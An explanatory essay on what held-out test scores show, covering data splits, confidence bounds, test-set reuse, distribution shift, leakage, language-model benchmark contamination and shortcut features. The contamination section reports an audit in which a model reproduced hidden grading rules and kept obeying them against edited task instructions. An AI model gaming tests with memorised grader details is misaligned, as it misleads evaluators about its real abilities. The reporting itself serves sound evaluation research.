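# What a held-out test set shows about performance on new datasets

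## The held-out test set and the claim made for it

A held-out test set is the part of a dataset that developers set aside before training a machine learning model and use only to score the finished model. Research papers report that score as their main evidence that a model works. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

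Testing models on held-out data became established in the late 1980s. Researchers had been promising since the 1960s to build machines that could translate and see, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much of the work, wanted to know whether they were making progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that the agency settled on shared datasets with concrete tasks, and scored models on examples they had not seen. One early result was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers of American English, each reading ten sentences. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in the textbook chapter *Datasets* that TIMIT already had separate training and test parts.

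### Three parts of one dataset

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, and its radiologists have marked each one as showing pneumonia or not. A team there wants a classifier, a program that scores how likely an X-ray is to show pneumonia and flags it when the score passes some cut-off. The team randomly splits the X-rays into three sets.

The model learns from the training set, say 7,000 scans. An algorithm compares the model's answers with the radiologists' labels and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the errors. The team uses the validation set, 1,000 scans, to make the choices that training leaves open, such as how large the model should be, when to stop training and where to put the cut-off. They try several versions, score each on the validation scans and keep the best. Its score will usually be a little too high, because the team picked it partly for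 happening to do well on those 1,000 scans. The team therefore keeps the remaining 2,000 scans, the test set, out of both steps.

The terms "external validation" and "validation set" can confuse readers. In medicine, external validation means testing a model on patients from another study, site or period, which is far more demanding than tuning it on a validation set.

The rule is that the team uses the test set only once, at the end. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in a statistics textbook that Barocas and colleagues quote, say it should be kept in a "vault" until then. Duda and Hart's 1973 textbook on pattern recognition calls breaking this rule "training on the testing data". *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge course handbook, gives an example. A student has 100 test items, on which an existing method scores 68% and the student's own method scores 64%. The student changes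 a setting and gets 62%, keeps experimenting, and reports the 77% from the eighth experiment. But on 100 items, chance alone easily moves a score by five points, so the best of eight scores will tend to overstate how good the method is. Using earlier test results to shape the model is called adaptivity. It is common, and popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

### What the score measures

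The hospital keeps producing scans and labels. Their distribution, D, is the pattern behind them, set by which patients come in, which machines take the images, and how the radiologists decide on labels. The usual assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each comes separately from the same D. Ten scans of one patient break the independence, and a new scanner halfway through the collection means the examples no longer share one distribution.

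The quantity the team would like to know is the model's risk, its expected error rate over the whole of D. For a model f, a scan x and its label y:

L(D) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, when (x, y) is a fresh draw from D.

Nobody can observe L(D) directly. The team can observe the error on the test set S:

L(S) = the number of scans in S that f gets wrong, divided by the number of scans in S.

Freiesleben and Zezulka spell out three conditions for using L(S) as an estimate of L(D). The test data must be independent of the model, which is the only condition the vault rule protects. The examples must also be i.i.d. draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

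Accuracy is one minus the error rate, and it is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 test scans show pneumonia. The model flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 190 of the 1,900 clear scans, so it gets 1,790 right, an accuracy of 89.5%. A program that always answers "no pneumonia" gets 1,900 right, or 95%, even though it detects no pneumonia. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on scans with pneumonia and the accuracy on clear scans. The model then scores (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%, and the program scores 50%, no better than guessing.

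A third measure, AUC (for "area under the curve"), does not depend on the cut-off. If each of the 100 pneumonia scans is paired with each of the 1,900 clear ones, the AUC is the share of those 190,000 pairs in which the pneumonia scan has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a high AUC can still flag many patients wrongly if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

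### Two meanings of "generalises"

People say a model "generalises" when it does well on new scans taken and labelled in the same way at the same hospital, but also when it does well on a new dataset that other people collected somewhere else or at another time. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization of NLP Models* that a common definition covers only new examples from the same source. They also observe that researchers in language processing typically rely on a held-out test set to assess generalisation, and tend to blame the data when a model then does badly elsewhere.

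The claim examined here is that a good score on an untouched test set guarantees success on new datasets as well. Few researchers would say this outright, but shortening "90% accurate on held-out data" to "90% accurate" implies it.

MNIST, for years a standard collection of handwritten digits, illustrates the difference between the two meanings. The US standards institute NIST had taken its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students, so a good test score showed that a model worked on a new population of writers. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups and split the mixture again. The test set then matched the training set, as the i.i.d. assumption requires, but a good score no longer showed that a model would work on a new population.

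Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) write in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that the assumption that a test score represents performance on new clinical data often fails. They add that scans in real use arrive without confirmed labels, so a hospital may find it hard even to measure the failure. Barocas and colleagues go further, arguing that a statement like "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" cannot be true or false, because the number depends so heavily on the choice of images.

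A blogger argues in *train test split* (2025) that such pessimism can go too far. When a team builds its test set to mirror closely the setting where the model will work, the score can be an excellent predictor, and many companies keep adding new cases to their test data to maintain that match. This seems right, but it doesn't justify the claim. Such a company can trust its score because it knows that the test cases and the future cases come from the same source, which the score itself cannot show. With text, this condition is hard even to state, because, as Elangovan and colleagues note, language processing has no formal definition of which texts are in-distribution, meaning from the same source as the training data.

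### How the source can change

Any difference between D and the new source, D′, is a distribution shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize the terminology, because the same thing had half a dozen names and one name had contradictory definitions. Their three main kinds of shift are still the standard ones. Below, P(x) is the frequency of different inputs, P(y) is the frequency of the labels, and P(y|x) is the chance of a label given an input.

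In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The second hospital has different scanners or older patients, but the correct label for any given image is unchanged. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as the common causes in medicine. The model performs worse if the second hospital's images are mostly of kinds that it already handled poorly or had never seen.

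**Label frequencies.** In label shift, also called prevalence shift, P(y) changes but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), does not. Suppose 5% of patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, but only 1% at the second. The model still detects 80% of the sick and correctly clears 90% of the healthy, so its balanced accuracy remains 0.85 and its accuracy barely moves, from 89.5% to 89.9%. But the share of its flags that are correct falls from about 30% to about 7%. A doctor who learned to interpret flags at the first hospital would greatly overestimate the chance that a flagged patient at the second has pneumonia.

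In concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(y|x), changes. For example, radiologists at the second hospital might label a faint shadow as pneumonia when those at the first would not. Castro and colleagues give differences in annotators' grading scales and experience as realistic causes. Without knowing how the labelling changed, they see no clear fix other than recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the data.

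Papers draw the boundaries between these types of shift differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the input causes the label, such as card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there was fraud. In diagnosis, the disease causes the image, so under their definitions a new scanner that alters how pneumonia looks would be a concept shift, although medical papers routinely call it covariate shift. Newer surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) define label shift and concept shift only by which probabilities change.

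In practice, several things also change at once. Castro and colleagues imagine that researchers train a brain-tumour model on high-resolution scans of mostly older patients, and clinics then use it with weaker scanners on a population with a different mix of ages. The image quality, the appearance of the brains and the mix of tumour types all change.

The right remedy depends on the kind of shift. Recalibrating a model's outputs can often correct for a pure change in prevalence, but Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that it may do serious harm when the real cause is a change of scanner. Some shifts are also hard to detect from the outputs. In the paper's mammography experiment with 250 test exams, monitoring the outputs caught only 25% of the scanner changes, while nearly all the methods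 that compared image features caught at least 80%.

### Taking a score difference apart

Now let the team score its finished model on a labelled test set S′ from the second hospital. The error was 10.5% at home and is 18% there. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a difference into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

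The equation holds because L(D) and L(D′) are each added once and subtracted once. It is useful because each bracket has a separate cause. Suppose we could observe the two risks, and they were 11% at the first hospital and 17% at the second. The difference of −7.5 points would then break down into −0.5, −6 and −1.

The −0.5 is the adaptivity gap, the difference between the old test score and the model's true risk at its own hospital. If the team didn't use S while developing the model, this gap comes only from chance in which cases were sampled for S. Tuning the model against S makes the score too favorable and can widen the gap well beyond what chance would produce.

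The −1 is the sampling gap, which Recht and colleagues call the "generalization gap". The model cannot have adapted to S′, which did not exist when the team built the model, so this gap is due to chance alone and shrinks as S′ grows. With 10,000 test examples, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is at most about ±1 percentage point.

The −6 is the distribution gap, the change in the model's risk between the two sources. Keeping the test set untouched controls the adaptivity gap but not the distribution gap. If one team keeps its test set untouched and another checks its own a hundred times, but both end up with the same model, they face the same distribution gap. This gap can also be large when the sources look alike. Recht and colleagues considered it the leading explanation for the drops they found on rebuilt versions of two well-known image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

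Two later papers, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), split the distribution gap into a part caused by a new mix of inputs and a part caused by a new relation between input and label. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of scans from portable machines and 8% of the rest. At the first hospital a quarter of the scans are portable, which gives the risk of 11%. At the second hospital half are, and that alone would raise the risk to 14%. If the second hospital's labelling habits then add three points of error on both types of scan, the risk reaches 17%. Half of the six-point gap therefore comes from the inputs and half from the labels. To calculate this split, the team needs labelled scans from the second hospital, though possibly far fewer than it would need to train a new model there.

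## What an untouched test set proves about its own dataset

If the examples in a test set are i.i.d. draws from the distribution D, and nobody used them to build or choose the model, then the model's test error is probably close to its risk on D, and a short calculation shows how close.

### The margin around one score

The usual tool is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Tutorials such as *Learning Bounds and the Test Set* (2025) still use it for this purpose. Write Z = 1 for each test scan that the model gets wrong and Z = 0 for each one it gets right. The test error L(S) is the average of the n values of Z. Each Z has the expected value L(D), because each scan is a fresh draw from D. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average lands τ or more away from that expected value:

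P(|L(S) − L(D)| ≥ τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nτ²)

To prove the bound, let Y be the number of errors on the test set minus the expected number, nL(D). For any positive number λ, Markov's inequality gives P(Y ≥ nτ) ≤ E[exp(λY)] / exp(λnτ), where E means the expected value. Since Y is a sum over independent scans, E[exp(λY)] is a product of n expectations, one per scan, and Hoeffding showed that each is at most exp(λ²/8). So P(Y ≥ nτ) is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnτ), which is smallest at λ = 4τ, where it equals exp(−2nτ²). The same argument gives the same bound for test errors that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

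Now let δ be the chance of a misleading test set that the team is willing to accept, say 5%. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for τ gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L(S) − L(D)| ≤ sqrt(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. Every scan must come from D, or the values of Z would not all have the expected value L(D). The scans must also be independent, or the expectation would not split into a product. The proof also assumes from the start that the team fixed the model f in advance. If the team chose f after looking at S, each scan influenced f, and f determines the Z of every other scan, so the values of Z are no longer independent. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that the average of a fixed function over a sample stays close to its expected value, but that this can fail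 when the function depends on the sample.

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 5%, the margin is sqrt(3.69/20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The hospital's 2,000 test scans give a margin of 3.0 points, so its test error of 10.5% puts the risk between 7.5% and 13.5%.

An exact calculation gives a narrower interval than Hoeffding's inequality because it accounts for the number of errors varying less from sample to sample when errors are rare. If the scans are i.i.d. and the model is fixed, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n flips of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every value of the risk under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For 10,000 examples, it extends at most about 1 percentage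 point either way, and only about 0.6 when the error rate is near 10%. For the hospital, it runs from about 9.2% to 11.9%.

The precision of a measured detection rate depends on how many test cases have the condition, which can be much smaller than n when the condition is rare. Of the hospital's 2,000 test scans, 100 had pneumonia, and the model flagged 80 of those. The exact interval for its detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%, and the other 1,900 scans don't narrow it because they contain no pneumonia to detect.

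The formula doesn't include the size of the model, how the team trained it or the number of training scans, so the guarantee is the same for a huge neural network and a doctor's rule of thumb. It also doesn't include L(D′), the risk at any other hospital. The first hospital could test on a million of its own scans and estimate its 11% risk almost perfectly, and its team would still have no way of knowing that the risk at the second hospital is 17%.

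### Many models on one test set

Teams rarely have only one model. Suppose the team trains k models, writes down the list, and only then scores them all on the test set. The chance that at least one score is off by τ or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound. That multiplies the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by k, and the margin becomes

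sqrt(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

This margin holds for all k models at once, so it also holds for whichever one scores best. Since k appears only inside a logarithm, the margin grows slowly as more models are tested. On 10,000 examples, testing 1,000 models instead of one widens the margin from 1.4 points to about 2.3, and testing a million widens it to about 3.0.

The exact binomial calculation again allows many more models to share a test set than Hoeffding's formula does. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applies the binomial calculation to ImageNet, the photo-classification benchmark, whose standard test set has 50,000 images. If each model is 75.6% accurate, 257,397 models could share the test set and, with 95% probability, every score would be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Hoeffding's formula would allow only about 550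 models.

Small test sets give wider margins of error. The student in the Cambridge handbook ran eight experiments on 100 items and reported the best result, 77%. Even if the student had fixed all eight settings beforehand, the margin would be 17 points, so the method's true score could be as low as 60%, well below the existing method's 68%.

### When earlier scores shape later models

The student did not choose the settings beforehand, and most developers don't either. This adaptivity invalidates the union bound over k models, because the list of models now depends on the test set.

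Mania and colleagues repair the argument by counting every model that a team might have tried, but this widens the margin. A test set of n examples can produce n + 1 different scores, from no errors to n errors. If each score would lead the team to a different next model, up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different models are possible by round k. The union bound has to cover all of them, since a different draw of test examples could have led to any one. The logarithm of the number of possible models is about k ln(n), so the margin grows roughly with the square root of k instead of the square root of ln(k). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, sqrt(k/n) is 32 percentage points, and sqrt(ln(k)/n) is 2.6.

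That is a worst case, but a fairly ordinary procedure can come close to it. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with a training set and a holdout set (another name for a held-out test set), each containing 10,000 examples with 10,000 variables per example. Every variable was random noise and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked the 500 variables that correlated most strongly with the labels in the training set, and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set and was large enough in both. A classifier that predicted each label by a vote among the remaining variables scored over 63% on the holdout set, but 50% on fresh data.

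The error came from checking each variable against the holdout set, although this looks like good practice. Some useless variables happen to agree with the holdout labels slightly more often than chance, and those pass the check. The vote adds up hundreds of these small coincidences, which made the result 13 points too high, almost ten times the margin for a single fixed model.

### The reusable holdout

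Dwork and colleagues proposed a method, called Thresholdout, that lets analysts keep using a test set without overfitting to it. The analysts have free access to the training set but can reach the test set only through a program. They submit a model, and the program computes its accuracy on both sets. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold (a few points plus some random noise), the program returns the training accuracy. The analysts learn that the model has not overfitted, and almost nothing else about the test set. If the figures differ by more, the program returns the test accuracy with random noise added. It stops answering once it has done this a fixed number of times.

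The noise makes the answers differentially private, a property computer scientists had developed to protect people's records in databases. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any single record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A team that sees only such answers can't fit its models to the quirks of particular test examples, because the answers would have been nearly as likely if any one of those examples had been different. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a team chooses a model this way, the chance that the model's average on the sample is off by more than ε is at most 6 exp(−ε²n), which is only slightly weaker than Hoeffding's bound for a fixed model.

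In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true 50%. When the researchers made 20 of the variables slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier, so the method didn't hide real patterns. However, the researchers used looser settings than the theory requires.

Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the test set, but only if the budget for overfitted models stays below roughly the square of that size. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler version, in which the permitted number of uses grows roughly as the square of the number of test examples. Thresholdout keeps the estimate of L(D) reliable but has no bearing on L(D′).

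### How much harm reuse does in practice

The theory suggests that popular test sets should have stopped working long ago. They mostly haven't.

The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public and a private part without telling contestants which examples are in which. Throughout the competition, contestants submit predictions for the whole test set and see their score on the public part. The final ranking uses their scores on the private part. If contestants adapt their models to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones. Because the split is random, a difference between the two scores can't come from a new data source.

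In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was within 2 points and as likely to be in one direction as the other, as chance would produce. One competition drew more than 35,000 submissions, and even its top tenth showed little sign of overfitting. Among the top entries in the other large competitions, the gaps were about one point at most.

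Five of the 34 had larger gaps, and the researchers found an explanation other than reuse for each. The organisers of one confirmed that its public and private parts were not i.i.d. Three others had a public or private part of about 200 examples or fewer. The fifth had some 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people, so its effective sample size was much smaller.

There was some overfitting, as statistically significant gaps were more common than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, and these were too small to matter much. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum and conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than test set reuse. The rebuilt image benchmarks of Recht and colleagues support this,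 since adapting models to the original test set does not explain the drops there either.

The Kaggle result is reassuring about large test sets, but it would be a mistake to extend it to a clinical study with a hundred patients. Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* describes a contest to diagnose autism from brain images, with €10,000 in prize money, in which the analysts did overfit the public set. Medical-imaging contests can have as few as 120 test cases, and the improvements that teams compete over may be smaller than the noise.

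Mania and colleagues think reusing large test sets does so little harm partly because models resemble each other. They compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If they had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the images and wrong on the same 4.7%.

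The union bound treats every model as a separate chance of getting a misleading score. But if the test set gives an accurate score for one model, its score for a second model that makes nearly the same mistakes can't be far off. A thousand similar models are therefore much less likely to include one with a misleading score than a thousand unrelated ones. By accounting for this similarity, Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many ImageNet models as the union bound alone allows, and for around 100 million under a stronger assumption about how the models' mistakes coincide.

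Those figures are for models fixed in advance, so they don't fully explain why adaptive reuse is harmless. Another possible explanation is that developers often use a new score only to check whether they have beaten their previous best, which reveals much less about the test set than the theory allows for. Mania and colleagues also cite a finding by Feldman and colleagues that having many classes helps. Several of these explanations are probably true together.

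### Leakage into a test set that nobody opened

A team can obey the vault rule and still get a misleading score. The guarantee requires the test examples to be independent of the model, but information about them can reach the model even if no one looks at the test set, a problem called leakage. *Train, Validation, and Test Sets*, a general chapter on splitting data, treats leakage as a problem with many forms, and the hospital could run into at least three.

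The archive may contain near-duplicates, such as a scan that someone exported again at another resolution. If one copy goes into the training set and the other into the test set, a model that has memorised the first will get the second right. Even a careful random split can separate the copies, so the team has to find the duplicates before splitting the data.

A random split can put scans from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Suppose each patient has two scans and the team randomly puts 70% of all scans in the training set. About 70% of the test scans then have their partner in the training set. The model might learn to recognise a patient's pacemaker or the shape of their ribs, and repeat the label from the training scan. Its test score might then be a fair estimate for patients who come back, but it would be too high for new patients, who are usually the ones the hospital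 cares about. Splitting by patient prevents this by keeping all of a person's scans in the same set.

Even then, scans of the same person are not independent draws. If the 2,000 test scans come from 200 patients with ten scans each, and the model gets either all ten of a patient's scans right or all ten wrong, the test set in effect has 200 examples. The Hoeffding margin is then 9.6 points, rather than the 3.0 the team would have calculated. The Kaggle competition with seven people had an extreme form of this problem.

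The third kind of leakage comes from preparing the data before splitting it. Suppose the team computes thousands of measurements from each scan, keeps the 500 that correlate best with pneumonia across all 10,000 scans, and then makes the split. The test labels helped to choose the measurements, much as the holdout labels did in the noise experiment, so even worthless measurements could produce a good score. Adjusting the brightness of every scan using the average over the whole archive is less dangerous, because it uses the test scans but not their labels, and one average over 10,000 scans reveals very little about any of them. The team can avoid this kind of leakage by working out every such step on the training scans alone and then applying it unchanged to the rest.

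### Test questions in a language model's training text

Leakage is much harder to prevent with language models, because they learn by predicting text from a large part of the web, and most benchmarks are on the web too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the ways test items can get into training data. A program that collects web pages can pick up a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its questions. Developers may train a model further on collections that include benchmark-like questions. Some developers deliberately add test items to raise their scores. Researchers call the result contamination.

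OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had created in 2024. Software engineers chose its 500 tasks from an earlier benchmark. In each task, a model must fix a real problem in one of 12 public Python projects, and automatic tests that the model doesn't see check whether the fix works. The benchmark became the standard measure of progress in coding.

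One reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about each task. Each could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. When given little more than a task's ID, Gemini produced the pattern that the original programmers had changed and the line numbers of the change.

The other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. A model that works only from the description will probably fail such a test, but a model that remembers the published fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details from the project's later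 release notes about the parameter that the hidden test required.

None of this shows how many points contamination adds, since a model might recall a task that it could have solved anyway. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment with 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model that hadn't seen the fact couldn't work it out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task could be scored with one version that had seen its fact and one that hadn't.

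Versions that had not seen the fact got about 25% right, the score expected from guessing. Versions that had seen it scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher, depending on the model and the type of task. The gains were nearly as large when Singh reworded the tasks, and were 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to their structure. These figures shouldn't be used to correct other scores, because ordinary benchmark questions can be solved without such exposure. But they show that contamination can raise a score by several points, and that rewording the questions doesn't necessarily remove the advantage.

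### Does contamination change the rankings?

If contamination raised every model's score by the same amount, comparisons between models would still be valid. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, argue that this is roughly what has happened. They analysed the answers of 47 public models to four benchmarks, in the original wording and in a paraphrase. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when some models were given an unfair advantage of about 16 points. In the real data, 95% of the advantages were below 3.5 points.

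Singh's results suggest that paraphrases are an imperfect check. Xiao and Cheng also found that comparing original and paraphrased scores failed to identify any of the models that other researchers had deliberately trained on paraphrased test questions. But when they compared the original ranking with one based on newly written questions, the correlation was still 0.972. The conclusion seems solid for the ranked models, though they are old, from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

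*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gives a much worse picture of newer models. It covers four base models, which are language models before their developers turn them into assistants. The test gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers, although none of these questions had appeared in the input. Only complete matches counted. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. One of the reproduced programming problems included a typing error from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

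The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is too harsh to prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, and the model could surely have solved some of those problems without having seen them. ERNIE's true average lies between 68.6 and 85.2, which could put it in any position, so the benchmarks fail to establish its rank, which was their purpose.

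The two papers don't really contradict each other. Xiao and Cheng say that rankings change only when some models are much more contaminated than others, and that this was rare among the models they examined. ERNIE seems to be much more contaminated than other models.

### What a private test set can repair

The obvious remedy is to keep the test questions secret. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks, 858 kept private to check for overfitting later, and 276 from the private code of start-up companies. The public tasks come from projects whose licences should discourage AI companies from training on the code.

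If the questions stay secret, exact copies of them stay out of the training text. The grading tests have to stay secret too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of the model Kimi K3.1 on tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor never did so. When the auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original rule.

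A lower score on private questions is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and only 15.7% of the start-up tasks. Contamination of the public tasks might explain some of that gap, but some of it may arise because the start-ups' code comes from a different source and is harder to work with. To separate the two effects, the private questions would have to come from the same distribution as the public ones, as they do in Kaggle's random split. Even the 858 private tasks that Deng and colleagues designed to mirror the public set come from different projects.

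Keeping a test set secret doesn't fix bad questions either. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a new audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate panel of engineers counted 249. The best pass rate on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the best model failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the review counted as broken. Some of those had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. For the rest, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model guessed the missing requirement or had seen it before.

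The hardest problem for private test sets is soft contamination, where training text contains the same problem as a test item in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They searched all of the later-stage data and a 1% sample of the rest. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers' filters for removing test questions look mostly for matching strings of text, and the best of them caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and well under 1% of the MBPP ones.

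Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both. Accuracy didn't improve on a related set of detective puzzles, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on them before the training. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, about the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The effect was smaller on other benchmarks.

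If the benchmark's owners had kept that second half private, comparing the public and private scores would not have revealed a problem, because both would have risen together. Hoeffding's inequality would still have applied, since the model had never seen the private items. The model had become better at MuSR puzzles, and its score was a sound estimate of its risk on that distribution. But it would be a mistake to read the extra 20 points as better reasoning in general.

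## How a model can pass the held-out test and fail on another dataset

Suppose the hospital's team collects a new dataset in which half the scans show pneumonia, and a model could recognise those scans by either of two features. One is a white patch in the lung, which matches the label on 90% of scans at every hospital. The other is the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. Doctors here use the portable machine for patients too ill to walk to the X-ray room, and in this dataset the word matches the label on 98% of scans. At other hospitals it matches on 50%, which is no better than chance.

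A model that relies on the patch scores 90% on the held-out test set and 90% on scans from other hospitals. A model that relies on the word scores 98% on the held-out set and 50% on the other hospitals' scans. The team sees only the held-out scores, so it picks the model that relies on the word. A larger held-out set wouldn't change the choice, because it would only make the 98% more precise.

The word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons that do not hold in others. The patch is a core feature, because it relates to the label in the same way in every dataset.

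### When the best model has to use the shortcut

Even a model that can use both features is most accurate on this dataset when it relies on the word alone. If the two features go wrong independently of each other, they disagree on 11.6% of scans, with the word right on 9.8% and the patch on 1.8%. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the word whenever they disagree, which means ignoring the patch. A better learning algorithm, or more scans from the same hospital, would only bring the model closer to that rule.

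*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls it a structural failure when the most accurate model on the original distribution has to use a shortcut. A high held-out score then conflicts with good behaviour elsewhere. Its example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous, sometimes perhaps because of things the photo didn't show, so the ink did improve the predictions. In practice, the network would be used to help make that judgement, before anyone had drawn the ink.

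Fixing a structural conflict looks like a mistake because it lowers the held-out score. If the hospital's team crops the word out of every scan, the model's score falls from 98% to 90%.

### When several models tie

If both features instead matched the label on 95% of the hospital's scans, they would disagree on 9.5% of those scans, and each would be right on half of the disagreements. A model that always follows the patch, one that always follows the word, and one that picks between them at random would therefore all score 95% on the held-out test. At other hospitals, where the patch still matches the label on 95% of scans but the word matches on only 50%, the three models would score 95%, 50% and 72.5% respectively.

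D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equal held-out scores but different behaviour on other data. Which model the team gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples.

Underspecification doesn't require a complicated model. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for T days. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch it, the number of infected people I grows according to

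dI/dt = (β − 1/T) × I

The early case counts therefore determine β − 1/T, but not β or T separately. An epidemic with β = 0.5 and T = 4 and one with β = 0.3 and T = 20 both start out growing at a rate of 0.25 a day, but at its peak the first has about 15% of the population infected at once and the second about 53%. In the simulations, fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on the fitting program's starting value for T. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

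A simple way to look for underspecification is to train the model several times, changing only the random seed, and compare the copies on new data. If the shortcut is clearly the better feature in the training data, every copy should fail in much the same way. If several solutions work equally well on the training data, some copies should do much better than others.

### One hundred copies of BERT

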